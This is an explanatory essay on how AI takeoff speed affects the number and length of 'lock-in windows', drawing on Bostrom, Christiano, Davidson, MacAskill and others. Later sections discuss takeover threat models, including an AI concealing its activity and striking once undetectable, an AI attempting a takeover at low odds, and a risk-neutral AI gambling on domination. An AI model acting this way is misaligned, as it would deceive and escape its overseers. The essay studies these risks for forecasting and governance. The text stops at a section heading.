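# How takeoff speed changes the number and length of lock-in windows

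## What takeoff speed, continuity and lock-in mean

An AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to ability far beyond it. Takeoff speed refers to how long that period lasts in calendar time. Lock-in is an event after which there is far less uncertainty about the long-run future of some feature of the world, such as who governs or which values the powerful hold. Takeoff and lock-in are linked because a takeoff could provide the means to make political, legal and moral arrangements last, and could also leave little time to choose them. A fast takeoff might concentrate the risk of lock-in in a few months, while a slow one might spread it over many smaller junctures. Whether this is so depends a good deal on how these terms are defined, and writers have used them in several ways.

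The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated takeoff speed in 2008, as *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts. Hanson expected something like the Industrial Revolution, with many inventors at work over decades. Yudkowsky expected AI to surpass human ability within a few hours to a few years, depending on where one starts counting. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, later argued for the gradualist side.

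### Measures of takeoff speed

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom measured takeoff by the time it takes to get from a machine of roughly human-level intelligence to strong superintelligence. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* quotes his definition of strong superintelligence, which requires a machine to vastly exceed "contemporary humanity's combined intellectual wherewithal". A slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. A takeoff of a few months is therefore moderate by this standard, though most people would call it very fast.

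Bostrom also gave a simple account of where speed comes from, which *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, sets out as an equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At some point, most of the effort comes from the AI itself, which Bostrom calls the crossover. If that effort then grows in proportion to the AI's intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance falls, growth is even faster, but if recalcitrance rises quickly enough, the takeoff is slow.

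Christiano's 2018 test uses the world economy, rather than the machine, to judge takeoff speed. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. It is fast if the one-year doubling happens without an earlier four-year doubling. Output now doubles about every 25 years, or just under 3 per cent growth a year. Doubling in four years takes about 19 per cent growth a year, and doubling in one year takes 100 per cent. Even a slow takeoff therefore includes four years of growth at nearly seven times today's rate before the first one-year doubling. The test depends on the order of these doublings and doesn't set a length for the takeoff. It also allows for the possibility that output never doubles within a year, which *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* labels "no takeoff".

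History offers few cases of a fast takeoff in this sense, and the Industrial Revolution is not one of them. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) examines estimates of world output for any doubling that was not preceded by another taking at most four times as long. It identifies one between 4000 and 3000 BC and, based on sparser records, probably another in the millennia before that, around the beginning of agriculture.

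Tom Davidson, who modelled takeoff for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, measures it as the time between AI that could readily do 20 per cent of the economy's cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, and AI that could readily do all of them. This avoids having to say when a machine is as intelligent as a person, which is hard to do for systems that beat people at some tasks and fail at others. The length of takeoff still depends on which tasks are counted. If only AI research tasks count, Davidson's takeoff is longer, because he expects AI to take over research before other work, so the period starts sooner. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND Corporation review, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) say the model helps decision-makers think about how long they would have to respond, but that a few very uncertain parameters dominate its output.

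More recent work uses milestones closer to what AI laboratories do. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a study of how to verify restraint in AI development, starts the takeoff at an "Automated Coder", a model that automates machine-learning engineering, and ends it at an AI that surpasses human scientists in every domain. This takes 18 months at full speed, with half of a laboratory's computing power going to capability research and 5 per cent to safety. The study takes the 18-month figure from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

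| Measure | From | To | What it tracks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Roughly human-level machine | Strong superintelligence | Machine ability, in calendar time |
| Christiano | World output doubles in four years | World output first doubles in one year | The economy, by the order of the two events |
| Davidson | AI able to do 20% of cognitive tasks | AI able to do 100% | Machine ability, in calendar time |
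| *Agreements Have a Clock* | Automated Coder | AI that surpasses scientists in every domain | Machine ability, in calendar time |

A figure for the length of takeoff is of little use without its start and end points, because the same events can be classified differently under different definitions. Suppose AI goes from human level to far beyond it in 18 months, inside a few laboratories, while the economy keeps growing at 3 per cent. Then the new systems reach the market and output doubles within a year. This takeoff is moderate by Bostrom's definition and fast by Christiano's. Davidson's interval might be several years, if AI had passed the 20 per cent mark long before anyone deployed it.

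*Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* describes Tobias Baumann's proposal to track the share of economic activity that comes from autonomous AI systems. The proposal also allows for "political time", an alternative to calendar time that adjusts for the rate of social change. This has some appeal for studying institutions, since a legislature that works with AI might get through more in 18 months than one does today. But political time is much harder to measure than calendar time.

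### Speed and continuity

Growth is continuous if AI passes through the intermediate levels of ability on its way up, and discontinuous if it jumps over them. Continuous growth can happen at any speed. The blogger Scott Alexander compares it to the side of Mount Everest, which is steep even though no spot on it is much higher or lower than the spot a millimetre away.

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) distinguishes several properties of AI takeoff that people often conflate. A takeoff is fast if AI moves very rapidly from one level of capability to a much higher and riskier one. It is discontinuous if that transition happens much faster than an extrapolation from history would have predicted, and concentrated if it leaves one actor or group with far more powerful AI than anyone else. A takeoff can be fast without being discontinuous or concentrated. The lock-in scenario in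 which a single winner settles everything therefore depends on concentration at least as much as on speed.

Researchers need a trend to tell whether a jump has occurred. Katja Grace, who studies the history of technological progress, measures a discontinuity in years: an advance that brings ten years of progress at once, measured at the previous rate, is a ten-year discontinuity. Choosing the trend is difficult. Technology advanced much faster in the nineteenth century than in the eighteenth, so a forecaster in 1800 who extended the previous century's trend would have underestimated later progress. But people who take a longer view of economic history see a series of growth modes, each faster than the last.

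Smooth growth can also feel sudden. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* imagines an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. When it goes from 5 to 15, somebody publishes a minor paper about a benchmark, but when it goes from 66 to 200, everything in society changes. The growth rate is the same throughout, but people could draw the smooth curve only in hindsight, once they knew which scale to use.

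Calling a continuous takeoff "slow" has caused a lot of confusion. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* argues that a smooth takeoff may well take less calendar time than an abrupt one, because useful intermediate systems can help with the research that leads to their successors. When takeoff depends on a single breakthrough, intermediate systems contribute little to that research. How much people can do during a takeoff therefore depends on both its continuity, which determines whether there are weaker systems to learn from, and its speed, which determines how long people have to learn from them.

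### Capability takeoff and impact takeoff

Capability takeoff is how fast AI systems improve. Impact takeoff is how fast their effects on the economy, the state and armed force grow. Bostrom and Davidson measure capability, and Davidson's 20 per cent refers to work that AI could do, whether or not any employer uses it for that work. Christiano measures impact. Sarma and colleagues also distinguish capability gains from diffusion, the spread of achieved capabilities through the economy. They point out that progress could advance rapidly inside laboratories while people outside saw little of it until the developers decided to release something.

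Takeoff speed is the rate at which the machines' intelligence changes, and the world around them need not change at the same rate. *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2017) uses this distinction to argue that a very quick takeoff would disrupt society less than a slow one if the first systems have the right values and keep them. The conclusion depends on that condition, but the distinction holds without it.

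Davidson expects impact to lag behind capability as long as AI does what its developers intend. New technologies take time to spread, workers and firms resist being replaced, and people will be wary of handing decisions to machines. He expects the reverse if AI systems have aims of their own, since they could at some point start acting without permission.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster and co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, has objected to measuring takeoff by gross domestic product (GDP). He argues that the date that matters is when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI, which he calls the point of no return. Advances in AI would cause both faster economic growth and the point of no return, but perhaps through different advances and after different delays. AI can speed up the whole economy only if it is cheaper than human workers and someone builds the factories,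 whereas a single system that costs a million dollars a day might be able to become the power behind a political faction. He compares this to European expansion. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, though world output had barely begun to accelerate.

Christiano chose output because he regards it as a good indicator of other transformative effects, including large military advantages. He and Kokotajlo differ over how closely economic and political power would rise together. Kokotajlo thinks the economy could lag or lead, and he warns against relying heavily on the colonial analogy. His objection shows that a calm economy would be poor evidence that there is still time, but it gives no reason to expect a short takeoff.

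### Lock-in

The most useful definition of lock-in for this question comes from *AGI and Lock-in* (Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, Forethought, 2023). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. A feature of the world locks in at a particular time if its long-run outcome is notably uncertain before then and much less uncertain afterwards, so that a much smaller set of outcomes still has a non-trivial probability. Human extinction is one example. Another is many independent groups leaving for space, after which nobody could ever again coordinate them all.

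Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman mean the uncertainty of an extremely well-informed observer who has watched millions of similar civilisations and is unsure only about effectively unpredictable things, such as the weather. A historian or spy who discovers something about the future therefore locks nothing in, because the discovery does not change that observer's forecast.

Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) defines lock-in by whether key aspects of civilisation are almost impossible to change. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman avoid this definition because it requires specifying who should be able to make the change, which is hard when some of those beings are machines built to dislike the change. They concede that their own definition does not distinguish a rash decision to freeze society from the settled judgement of people who have thought for a long time and would still listen to an argument.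 Lock-in is not always bad under their definition, since a lasting guarantee of basic rights would also count.

The philosopher Will MacAskill calls this the best definition of lock-in he knows, but in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) he prefers the term "persistent path-dependence". "Lock-in" suggests that nobody can change course, but in the cases that worry him most, the people in power could do so at any time and never do. It also suggests a state that stays the same, whereas one country's victory in a race to build superintelligence might shape everything that followed even if its government later changed beyond recognition. By "persistent path-dependence" he means effects that could easily have failed to occur, that last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and that predictably alter how good the future is. He sees lock-in as a large amount of persistent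 path-dependence, since nobody can say how much uncertainty is "notable" or what reduction is "significant". This is a fair point, and the same difficulty arises in dating the end of a window.

No arrangement so far has lasted that long. Past regimes ended because rulers died, successors wanted other things, soldiers changed sides or foreigners invaded. MacAskill describes how advanced AI could remove these causes. A dominant power could train an AI to understand a constitution and aim to enforce it, put it in charge of robot soldiers and police, and store copies in many places. If faults affect the copies independently, the chance that they corrupt a majority falls exponentially as the number of copies grows. If an enforcer learned so much on the job that its goals might have drifted, the regime could reload the original version to check it. Rulers might never die, if they were digital minds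 or if medicine ended ageing. They could also design successors who wouldn't want to rebel, by choosing the preferences of new AI systems and perhaps of their own children. And if star systems prove far easier to defend than to conquer, the groups that first settle them could hold them indefinitely, even without a world government.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman stress that their argument is about whether lock-in is feasible. It assumes that people can reliably give an AI the aims they intend, which remains an unsolved problem. They are confident that an institution could preserve information and defend itself against challengers. They are less sure that the aims of a system that keeps learning would stay fixed, though they think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate such drift if it wanted to. Their argument requires only human-level AI, so the means of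 lock-in could appear near the start of a takeoff, though perhaps not immediately. Lock-in could also become permanent in stages, since a group can use a short hold on power to secure a longer one. MacAskill calls this lock-in escape velocity.

### Lock-in windows

A lock-in window is the period in which deliberate action can still change a feature that is about to lock in. It opens when a lasting arrangement becomes achievable, either because the technology to enforce one has arrived or because someone has started making the choices it will depend on. It closes when the feature locks in, or earlier if the people who would change the outcome lose the power to do so. For example, the window for deciding how star systems are divided might open when settling them becomes practical, or when governments start negotiating the rules, and close when the first settlers can defend what they hold. A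 window's junctures are the decisions and events within it that help determine the outcome.

This is a working definition, and where a window begins and ends is partly a matter of convention, because influence usually fades gradually. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman note that an institution could become more stable over decades or centuries without its values locking in at any sharp point, and Kokotajlo expects his point of no return to be an extended period. Suppose the public's influence over some arrangement halves every six months. The window lasts six months if it closes when half of the influence has gone, and about twenty months if it closes when nine tenths has gone. The number of windows involves a similar choice. Rules for AI in the army, the police and the courts count as three windows if a country can still revise each after the others are locked in, and as one if whoever controls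 the army's AI can dictate the rest.

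## How the pace of change alters the number and length of windows

A fast takeoff and a slow one could bring the same developments in the same order. Suppose that in both, AI becomes able to do most of a government's clerical work, then to break into computer systems without help, then to do scientific research, and then to command robots that can fight. Each development raises questions whose answers may last, such as who may own the systems and whose orders they follow. The four developments might come five years apart in the slow takeoff and five weeks apart in the fast one, so people in the fast one would have far less time to settle one set of questions before the next comes up.

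### Gaps and response times

Whether the gap between developments, w, is too short depends on who has to act in it. An institution's response time, R, is how long it needs to notice a development, decide what to do and put the decision into effect. If each development calls for one decision, and the decision stays open until the institution has dealt with it, then on average R/w decisions are open at once.

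Suppose the response time R is 18 months, though actual response times vary widely between institutions. If the gap w is 48 months, R/w is 0.375, so the institution has one such decision unfinished three eighths of the time and never has two at once. If the gap is 6 months, R/w is 3, so the institution always has three unfinished decisions.

This is an instance of Little's law, a theorem about queues. The average number of items in a system equals the rate at which they arrive multiplied by the average time each one spends there. *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* (Little, 2011) explains that someone standing in a queue adds to the count of people waiting and to the total waiting time at the same moment, so both averages come from the same area under a graph of queue length against time. The law is exact over a finite period, whatever order the items are dealt with in. It also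 doesn't require items to arrive at a steady rate, which is useful here because developments in a takeoff would probably not be evenly spaced.

The law is only a piece of accounting. Three open decisions can be handled at the same time if they fall to separate bodies, such as a medicines regulator, a defence ministry and a court. They become a problem when all three need the same few people, such as a head of government or one overworked committee. Suppose a committee takes one question at a time and spends 18 months on each. If a new question arrives every 6 months, eight arrive in four years, and the committee finishes two. Later questions also wait longer before anyone starts on them, so response time grows with the backlog.

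### Technology speeds up more than people do

If institutions sped up as much as technology did, R and w would shrink together and their ratio would stay the same. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) explains why this is unlikely with a thought experiment in which the discoveries and upheavals of 1925 to 2025 all happen in the ten years after 1925. In this scenario, about 200 days separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first test of an atomic bomb. The Second World War lasts about seven months, and thirty newly independent states write constitutions within a year. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum.

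Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that with only 24 hours to decide, they would probably have taken a quite different and much riskier course. This is good evidence that time mattered in that crisis. However, the 31-hour figure is a little misleading because it comes from speeding up everything, including the crisis itself. If people also thought and talked ten times as fast, they could deliberate as much in 20 minutes as they did over the original decision. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves note that under a uniform acceleration, the same events would just happen sooner.

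The second thought experiment is closer to the real difficulty. Technology advances as it did from 1925 to 2025, but everyone is awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day, so people have a tenth of the waking time to understand each new development. The missile crisis would still take 13 days, but weapons and surveillance would advance in that time as much as they used to in four months. If only technology speeds up tenfold, a 48-month gap shrinks to 4.8 months and the ratio R/w rises from 0.375 to 3.75. If institutions also doubled their speed, perhaps with AI advisers, the ratio would still rise fivefold.

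Institutions are slow partly because of their own rules. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which held its key meeting on emergency authorisation of the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results. A rule that the agency must publish notice of such meetings at least 15 days ahead may have caused the delay, even though nearly everyone wanted the agency to hurry in the emergency. A legislature could change a notice rule quickly, but it is much harder to change how long people take to learn an unfamiliar subject or to trust a rival enough to sign a treaty.

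Technological progress would also speed up unevenly. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the largest acceleration in fields that advance by reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computer science, and a smaller one where experiments are slow or expensive, as in particle physics and drug development. Some gaps between developments would therefore shrink much more than others, and the developments could arrive in a different order. An institution that prepared for them in the expected order might prepare for the wrong one first.

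### Acceleration and merging

A steady pace, even a quick one, is easier to handle than one that keeps rising. Suppose a first development arrives in month 0 and six more follow, after gaps of 24, 12, 6, 3, 1.5 and 0.75 months. The gaps add up to 47.25 months. An institution with a response time of 18 months that could work on any number of questions at once would have this timetable:

| Development | Arrives in month | Response complete in month | Months until the next |
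|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 18 | 24 |
| 2 | 24 | 42 | 12 |
| 3 | 36 | 54 | 6 |
| 4 | 42 | 60 | 3 |
| 5 | 45 | 63 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 46.5 | 64.5 | 0.75 |
| 7 | 47.25 | 65.25 | – |

The last five developments arrive within 11.25 months, less than one response time, so the institution has to start responding to all five before it has finished responding to any. When its response to development 3 takes effect, development 7 is already nearly seven months old.

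If the same seven developments came at equal intervals of just under eight months, no more than three decisions would be open at once, compared with five in the accelerating case. The average number open, from the first development to the last response, is about 1.9 in both cases, as follows from Little's law, so the average does not show this difference. A government that planned its staff around the average pace of the four years would have too many people at the start and far too few at the end.

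Windows that overlap this much merge. Two windows are effectively separate if people can see how one decision turned out before they have to make the other. With a gap of 48 months and a response time of 18 months, a government that let AI into its police force would have 30 months of experience to draw on before it faced the same question about the army. If the two questions come up six weeks apart, the government has to answer both on the same evidence, and any mistake in its reasoning about the police will probably carry over to its rules for the army.

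Merging lets negotiators trade a concession on one question for a gain on another, and rules written at the same time are more likely to fit together. But making one large decision removes the chance to learn from several smaller ones. In the example, the institution has settled only two of the seven questions by the time the last one arrives.

A discontinuity removes windows altogether. Suppose AI jumps from the second level of some scale to the seventh. The windows for the four levels in between never open, because AI is never at those levels. The questions they would have raised all come up at level seven, before anyone has had the chance to watch a weaker system at work. A very fast continuous takeoff might instead pass through those four levels in four weeks. In a takeoff that short, continuity mainly helps people who can act quickly. A legislature that needs 18 months would gain almost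 nothing from the four weeks, but a laboratory's safety team that can test a new model in three days would get several chances to find a problem that a jump would not give it.

Continuous growth can also lengthen response times, because people have to notice a change before they can respond to it. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that if every advance is modest, people may find it hard to agree that anything serious is happening. They suggest agreeing in advance on an event that marks the start of the rapid period, such as AI doing half the work of machine-learning researchers. This would shorten response times only if someone could measure that share reliably and the companies concerned reported it honestly.

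### A modelled takeoff curve

The halving gaps are an invented pattern, but models of takeoff produce something similar. The economist Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models the same 18-month takeoff as *Agreements Have a Clock*. Capability, F, is an index that runs from 0 at the start of the takeoff, the Automated Coder, to 1 at its end. It grows according to this equation:

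dF/dt = φ(F) × (xK)^ε

The left-hand side is the speed of progress, or how much capability increases per month. K is the laboratory's total computing power, which doubles every six months. The share of it used for capability research is x, which is one half at full speed. The exponent ε is one half, so doubling the speed of progress takes four times as much research computing power. φ(F) is how productive research is when researchers can use AI of capability F. Gan assumes that it rises tenfold over the takeoff, so the same amount of computing power produces progress ten times as fast at the end as at the start.

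Computing power grows eightfold in 18 months, which multiplies the speed of progress by the square root of eight, or about 2.8. Better AI multiplies it by another ten, so progress is about 28 times as fast at the end as at the beginning.

With the published parameters, the equation has a simple solution, where t is the number of months since the Automated Coder:

1 − 10^(−F) = 0.49 × (2^(t/12) − 1)

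Solving it for each quarter of the capability range gives the following times:

| Part of the capability range | Months it takes | Complete by month |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 11.0 | 11.0 |
| Second quarter | 4.1 | 15.1 |
| Third quarter | 1.9 | 17.0 |
| Last quarter | 1.0 | 18.0 |

The first half of the range takes about 15 months and the second half about 3. After a year, two thirds of the way through the takeoff, AI has covered only 29 per cent of the range. A government that judged the pace from that first year would expect to have several more years. If it then began a response that took six months, the response would take effect as the takeoff ended.

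Gan makes clear that these numbers illustrate a scenario and do not estimate what will happen. The 18 months are a judgement by forecasters, and the tenfold gain in research productivity is an assumption. The first half would still be longer than the second under some other assumptions. If computing power stayed constant and the takeoff still took 18 months, the two halves would take about 14 and 4 months. If better AI did not speed up research, they would take about 11 and 7. The halves would be equal only if computing power stayed constant and better AI did not speed up research.

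The shape also limits what a slower takeoff would achieve. Suppose research is harder throughout, so that the takeoff lasts 36 months instead of 18, while computing power still doubles every six months. The first half of the range then takes about 32 months, 17 more than before, and the second half takes about 4, little more than one month longer than before. If the hardest decisions come late, the total length of a takeoff is a poor guide to how much time people will have for them.

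This curve may not carry over to politics, for two reasons. Each quarter of the index multiplies research productivity by about 1.8, but equal steps on the index may not raise equal numbers of political questions. If most of the important questions came up in the first quarter, institutions would have 11 months for them. The curve also describes capability inside a laboratory, so a window that depends on something physical, such as how many robot soldiers a state has built, could stay open for some time after the curve reaches the top.

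### What closes a window

Faster AI progress shortens windows that close when AI gains a new capability. It doesn't change the length of windows that close on dates people have set, such as an election or a treaty's review conference.

Further progress in AI can make some policies unworkable, including limits on computing power. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines how governments might lose the ability to restrain AI development. The policy it considers would ban training runs above a certain amount of computing power and gather large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres. This works only as long as dangerous models need large clusters, but better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed for a given level of ability, by a factor of 3 to 60 each year according to the estimates Barnett cites.

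Suppose that training a dangerous model takes 10,000 chips today, and that inspectors can reliably find a cluster of that size but not one of ten chips. Inspection would stop working once the requirement had fallen a thousandfold. That would take about 6.3 years if the requirement fell by a factor of 3 each year, and about 20 months if it fell by a factor of 60. An institution that takes 18 months to respond could act in time in either case, but with only about two months to spare in the second. If AI then made algorithmic research ten times as fast, the two periods would shrink to about seven and a half months and two months, and both would be too short for the institution to act.

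The window would end more gradually than the arithmetic implies, because governments could lower the limit and monitor smaller clusters. Control would become steadily more expensive and intrusive before it became impossible. Other windows of this type do end abruptly. Once a developer has trained a dangerous model, nobody can prove to a rival state that every copy is gone. The files for the largest open models take up only about a terabyte, and a model that needed tens of thousands of chips to train can run on a few.

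Barnett lists fifteen ways in which governments could lose the option of restraint and rates how reversible each one is. The five rated almost impossible to reverse are all advances in AI or releases of it, such as continued progress in algorithms and the release of a dangerous model. Of the four rated reversible, three are political: the influence of AI companies, states' refusal to allow inspections, and a lack of enforcement. These ratings are one researcher's judgement, but they suggest that windows closed by progress in AI are usually harder to reopen than those closed by politics. Barnett also argues that there will be no clear sign just before a point of no return. If so, institutions may not know how long they have to act.

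Faster progress also means more developments between elections. A US president's term lasts 48 months however fast AI advances. If developments come 48 months apart, voters have one to consider at each presidential election, but if they come 6 months apart, voters have eight and only one vote with which to respond to them all. In the halving example, all seven developments could fall within a single term. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that company chief executives often stay in post for about as long as politicians do, and that replacing either can take months or years. The people in charge at the start of a short takeoff would therefore probably still be in charge at the end.

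A faster takeoff also spans fewer scheduled decision points, such as elections. A takeoff of 20 years would include five US presidential elections, while one of 18 months that began at a random time would have only a three in eight chance of including one. Even if the technology required the same decisions in both cases, the slower takeoff would give voters more chances to remove a government that had decided badly.

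Many windows close either on a set date or when a capability arrives, whichever comes first. A treaty review in month 60 is no help if the matter locks in during month 36. When progress is slow, the date usually comes first and institutions can plan around it. As progress gets faster, more windows close before the date on which people had planned to use them.

An institution misses a window when the window is shorter than its response time. If each window in the halving example closes when the next development arrives, an institution with a response time of 18 months can use only the 24-month window and misses the other five. Halving its response time to 9 months lets it also use the 12-month window, and each further halving adds one more. If developments instead arrived steadily every 6 months, an institution with a response time under 6 months would miss no windows. Making institutions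 faster therefore helps much more in a takeoff that is fast but steady than in one that keeps accelerating. Starting early has the same effect as a shorter response time. An institution that needs 18 months and begins 12 months before a development arrives needs only a 6-month window.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a current example of this mismatch. The best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect. Some rules require extra precautions based on how much computing power was used to train a model. Developers have since found ways to make models more capable by using more computing power when the models run, which these rules may not cover. Lawmakers can still amend the rules, so the window has not closed, but they have to revisit them before seeing whether the original versions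 worked.

A window too short for a legislature to act in may still be long enough for others. A company's board can change its policy on a new model within days, and a president can sign an order overnight. If the important windows last two months, people who can decide within two months will largely shape the lasting arrangements.

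## The case that a fast takeoff concentrates lock-in into months

Some writers expect a fast takeoff to settle much of the long-run future within months. They think that whoever is ahead when AI starts to improve itself will soon be too far ahead for anyone to stop, and that the same AI systems will give this leader the means to stay in power. The leader might be a company, a government or the AI itself.

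### From takeoff speed to decisive strategic advantage

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom calls such a lead a decisive strategic advantage, meaning technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. His argument from takeoff speed to lock-in runs roughly as follows:

1. A project builds a machine of roughly human-level ability and improves it until the crossover, when the machine takes over most of the work.
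2. Progress then speeds up, so the takeoff is more likely to last days, months or a few years than decades.
3. Rival projects are rarely level. Countries acquired nuclear weapons and rockets years apart, and gaps between AI projects might be similar.
4. If the takeoff is shorter than the gap, the leader reaches superintelligence before the runner-up's takeoff has begun.
5. The leader uses its superintelligence to stop the others and becomes a "singleton", a single power at the top of the world order that nobody can challenge. The singleton's values then shape the long-run future.

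Takeoff speed matters most in step 4. Suppose the runner-up is six months behind. If a takeoff lasts three months, the leader finishes three months before its rival begins. If it lasts five years, the leader is only a tenth of the way through when its rival begins, and their takeoffs mostly overlap. However, *Superintelligence* (2020), a blog's summary of the relevant chapter, quotes Bostrom as saying that the leader could gain a decisive advantage "even if the takeoff is not fast", because growth after the crossover would be so steep.

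Christiano, who expects a gradual takeoff, accepts part of this argument. In the discussion under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on the book, he agreed that there were several reasons to expect someone to gain such an advantage if AI improved very quickly, especially if few people had seen it coming. He saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional without rapid change.

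He and Bostrom therefore differ mainly over whether the takeoff will be fast, and Bostrom's case is weaker on this point. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* calls his arguments for a fast takeoff circular, since each is plausible only if some key part of the takeoff is already fast. Grace set out the argument formally in *Superintelligence 6* and doesn't think it holds either. She also points out that before the crossover, most of a project's improvement comes from the rest of the world, so the rest of the world must be improving at a similar rate. A leader would start to pull away only after the crossover.

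### What a lead is worth

The value of a lead depends on how fast capability is growing. If two projects both double their capability every D months and one is L months ahead, the leader's capability is always 2^(L/D) times the follower's. A six-month lead makes the leader about 1.4 times as capable if capability doubles every year, and 64 times as capable if it doubles every month.

| Lead | Doubling every 12 months | Every 6 months | Every 3 months | Every month |
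|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.06 | 1.12 | 1.26 | 2 |
| 2 months | 1.12 | 1.26 | 1.59 | 4 |
| 6 months | 1.41 | 2 | 4 | 64 |

If capability growth speeds up during the takeoff, a small lead in capability can become a large one even though the time gap between leader and follower doesn't grow. In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill expects even a small lead to become decisive quickly because capability would grow faster than exponentially.

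The calculation assumes that the gap stays at six months, as it would if the follower repeated the leader's path on its own. A follower that copies the leader could shorten it, and AI would help with copying as well as with research. If growth and copying both became twelve times faster, the gap would shrink to half a month and the ratio would still be 1.4.

The leader's advantage is also temporary if capability levels off, because the follower reaches the same plateau six months later and the ratio falls back to 1. The leader would therefore have about six months to make its advantage permanent. A leader who waited longer would lose the chance, which is a strong reason to expect the important events to come close together.

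However, a side with sixty-four times its rival's research ability would not necessarily have sixty-four times the power. It might develop a weapon that the rival can't counter, or nothing of military use before the rival catches up. Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, writes in *Not all short timelines are created equal* that the first country to develop AGI would probably gain a decisive strategic advantage if a six-month lead in AI became a centuries-long lead in weapons technology.

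The leader's size matters too. Christiano noted that even if a project with a billion-dollar budget became a thousand times as productive, it would still be smaller than the world's armed forces. A large company or a state would start from a much stronger position.

Secrecy can help the leader, since rivals who don't know how far behind they are won't unite against it in time. But a project that hides its work can't sell it, and so gives up the revenue and outside help that sales would bring. Spies and departing employees also spread what the project learns. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argues against the view that other projects will be only slightly less powerful than the front-runner and that coalitions will form to balance it. A rival with nuclear weapons can also threaten the leader's data centres, no matter how weak its own AI is.

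The American monopoly on atomic weapons from 1945 to 1949 is probably the closest historical case. One member of Grace's reading group thought the United States could have dominated the world by attacking Soviet cities and quickly building more bombs. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and would probably have responded to the loss of a few cities by overrunning the rest of Europe. The United States never tried, so nobody knows whether its advantage was decisive, but the case shows that a government can hold a great military advantage for four years without using it to take over the world. A third member suggested that an AI with no aversion to risk might take a gamble that a government would refuse.

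Governments may act on the belief that a lead is decisive even if it isn't. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, asserts in *The Free World Must Prevail* that superintelligence will give a decisive economic and military advantage, and that the free world's survival is at stake in the race to build it. A government that agreed with him would find it very hard to slow down, even if its safety researchers advised it to.

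### One chance with the first dangerous system

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, are more concerned with the AI than with whoever builds it. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), divides AI development at the point where an AI could kill everyone if it preferred to. Researchers can test their methods and learn from failures only before that point, but they need the methods to work after it, when a failure would leave nobody alive to improve them.

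Yudkowsky and Soares compare testing an AI before it can take over to testing a colleague, Bob, before making him dictator of a country. You could first make him mock dictator of a town, but the townspeople could still beat him up, so his good behaviour there would reveal little about what he would do with an army. Yudkowsky and Soares don't think deceiving the AI would solve the problem, because an AI that falls for imitation weapons is less capable than one that could build real ones. Having several superintelligences police each other wouldn't solve it either, since that scheme would also face its first real test when failure was fatal.

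This argument doesn't depend on a fast takeoff, as Yudkowsky says in the comments on *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post by the computer scientist Boaz Barak. Even if progress is continuous, he argues, methods that work before the point still have to carry over to the conditions after it. But a faster takeoff would leave people less prepared. If AI goes from harmless to lethal in three months, researchers see few systems in between and have little time to study each.

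The systems in between could also be misleading. In *Comments on "Takeoff Speeds"* (2021), a discussion with Christiano, Yudkowsky argues that an AI able to conceal 95 per cent of its activity would wait, because it would expect its operators to catch it, while one able to conceal everything would strike. A small gain in ability could then cause a large change in behaviour, with no minor rebellion beforehand as a warning.

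One commenter on Barak's post replies that methods often carry over to new conditions, just as a machine built in America usually works in Australia. Another suggests that an AI might attempt a takeover with only a 10 per cent chance of success if it expected more powerful AIs to come later, and that the attempt would warn people. Barak expects increasingly large failures long before any that could kill everyone. Lawfare's review of the book lists the difficulty of alignment and the events before the first superhuman system among the questions that Yudkowsky and Soares leave open. Yudkowsky and Soares make a good case that the last test will differ from the earlier ones, but it is less clear that the difference will make well-tested methods fail.

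Even if they are right, the single chance concerns only whether the AI will turn on people. Failure would lock in almost everything else at the same time, but after a success, people would still have to decide who commands the AI and who benefits from it.

### Why the winner would entrench itself

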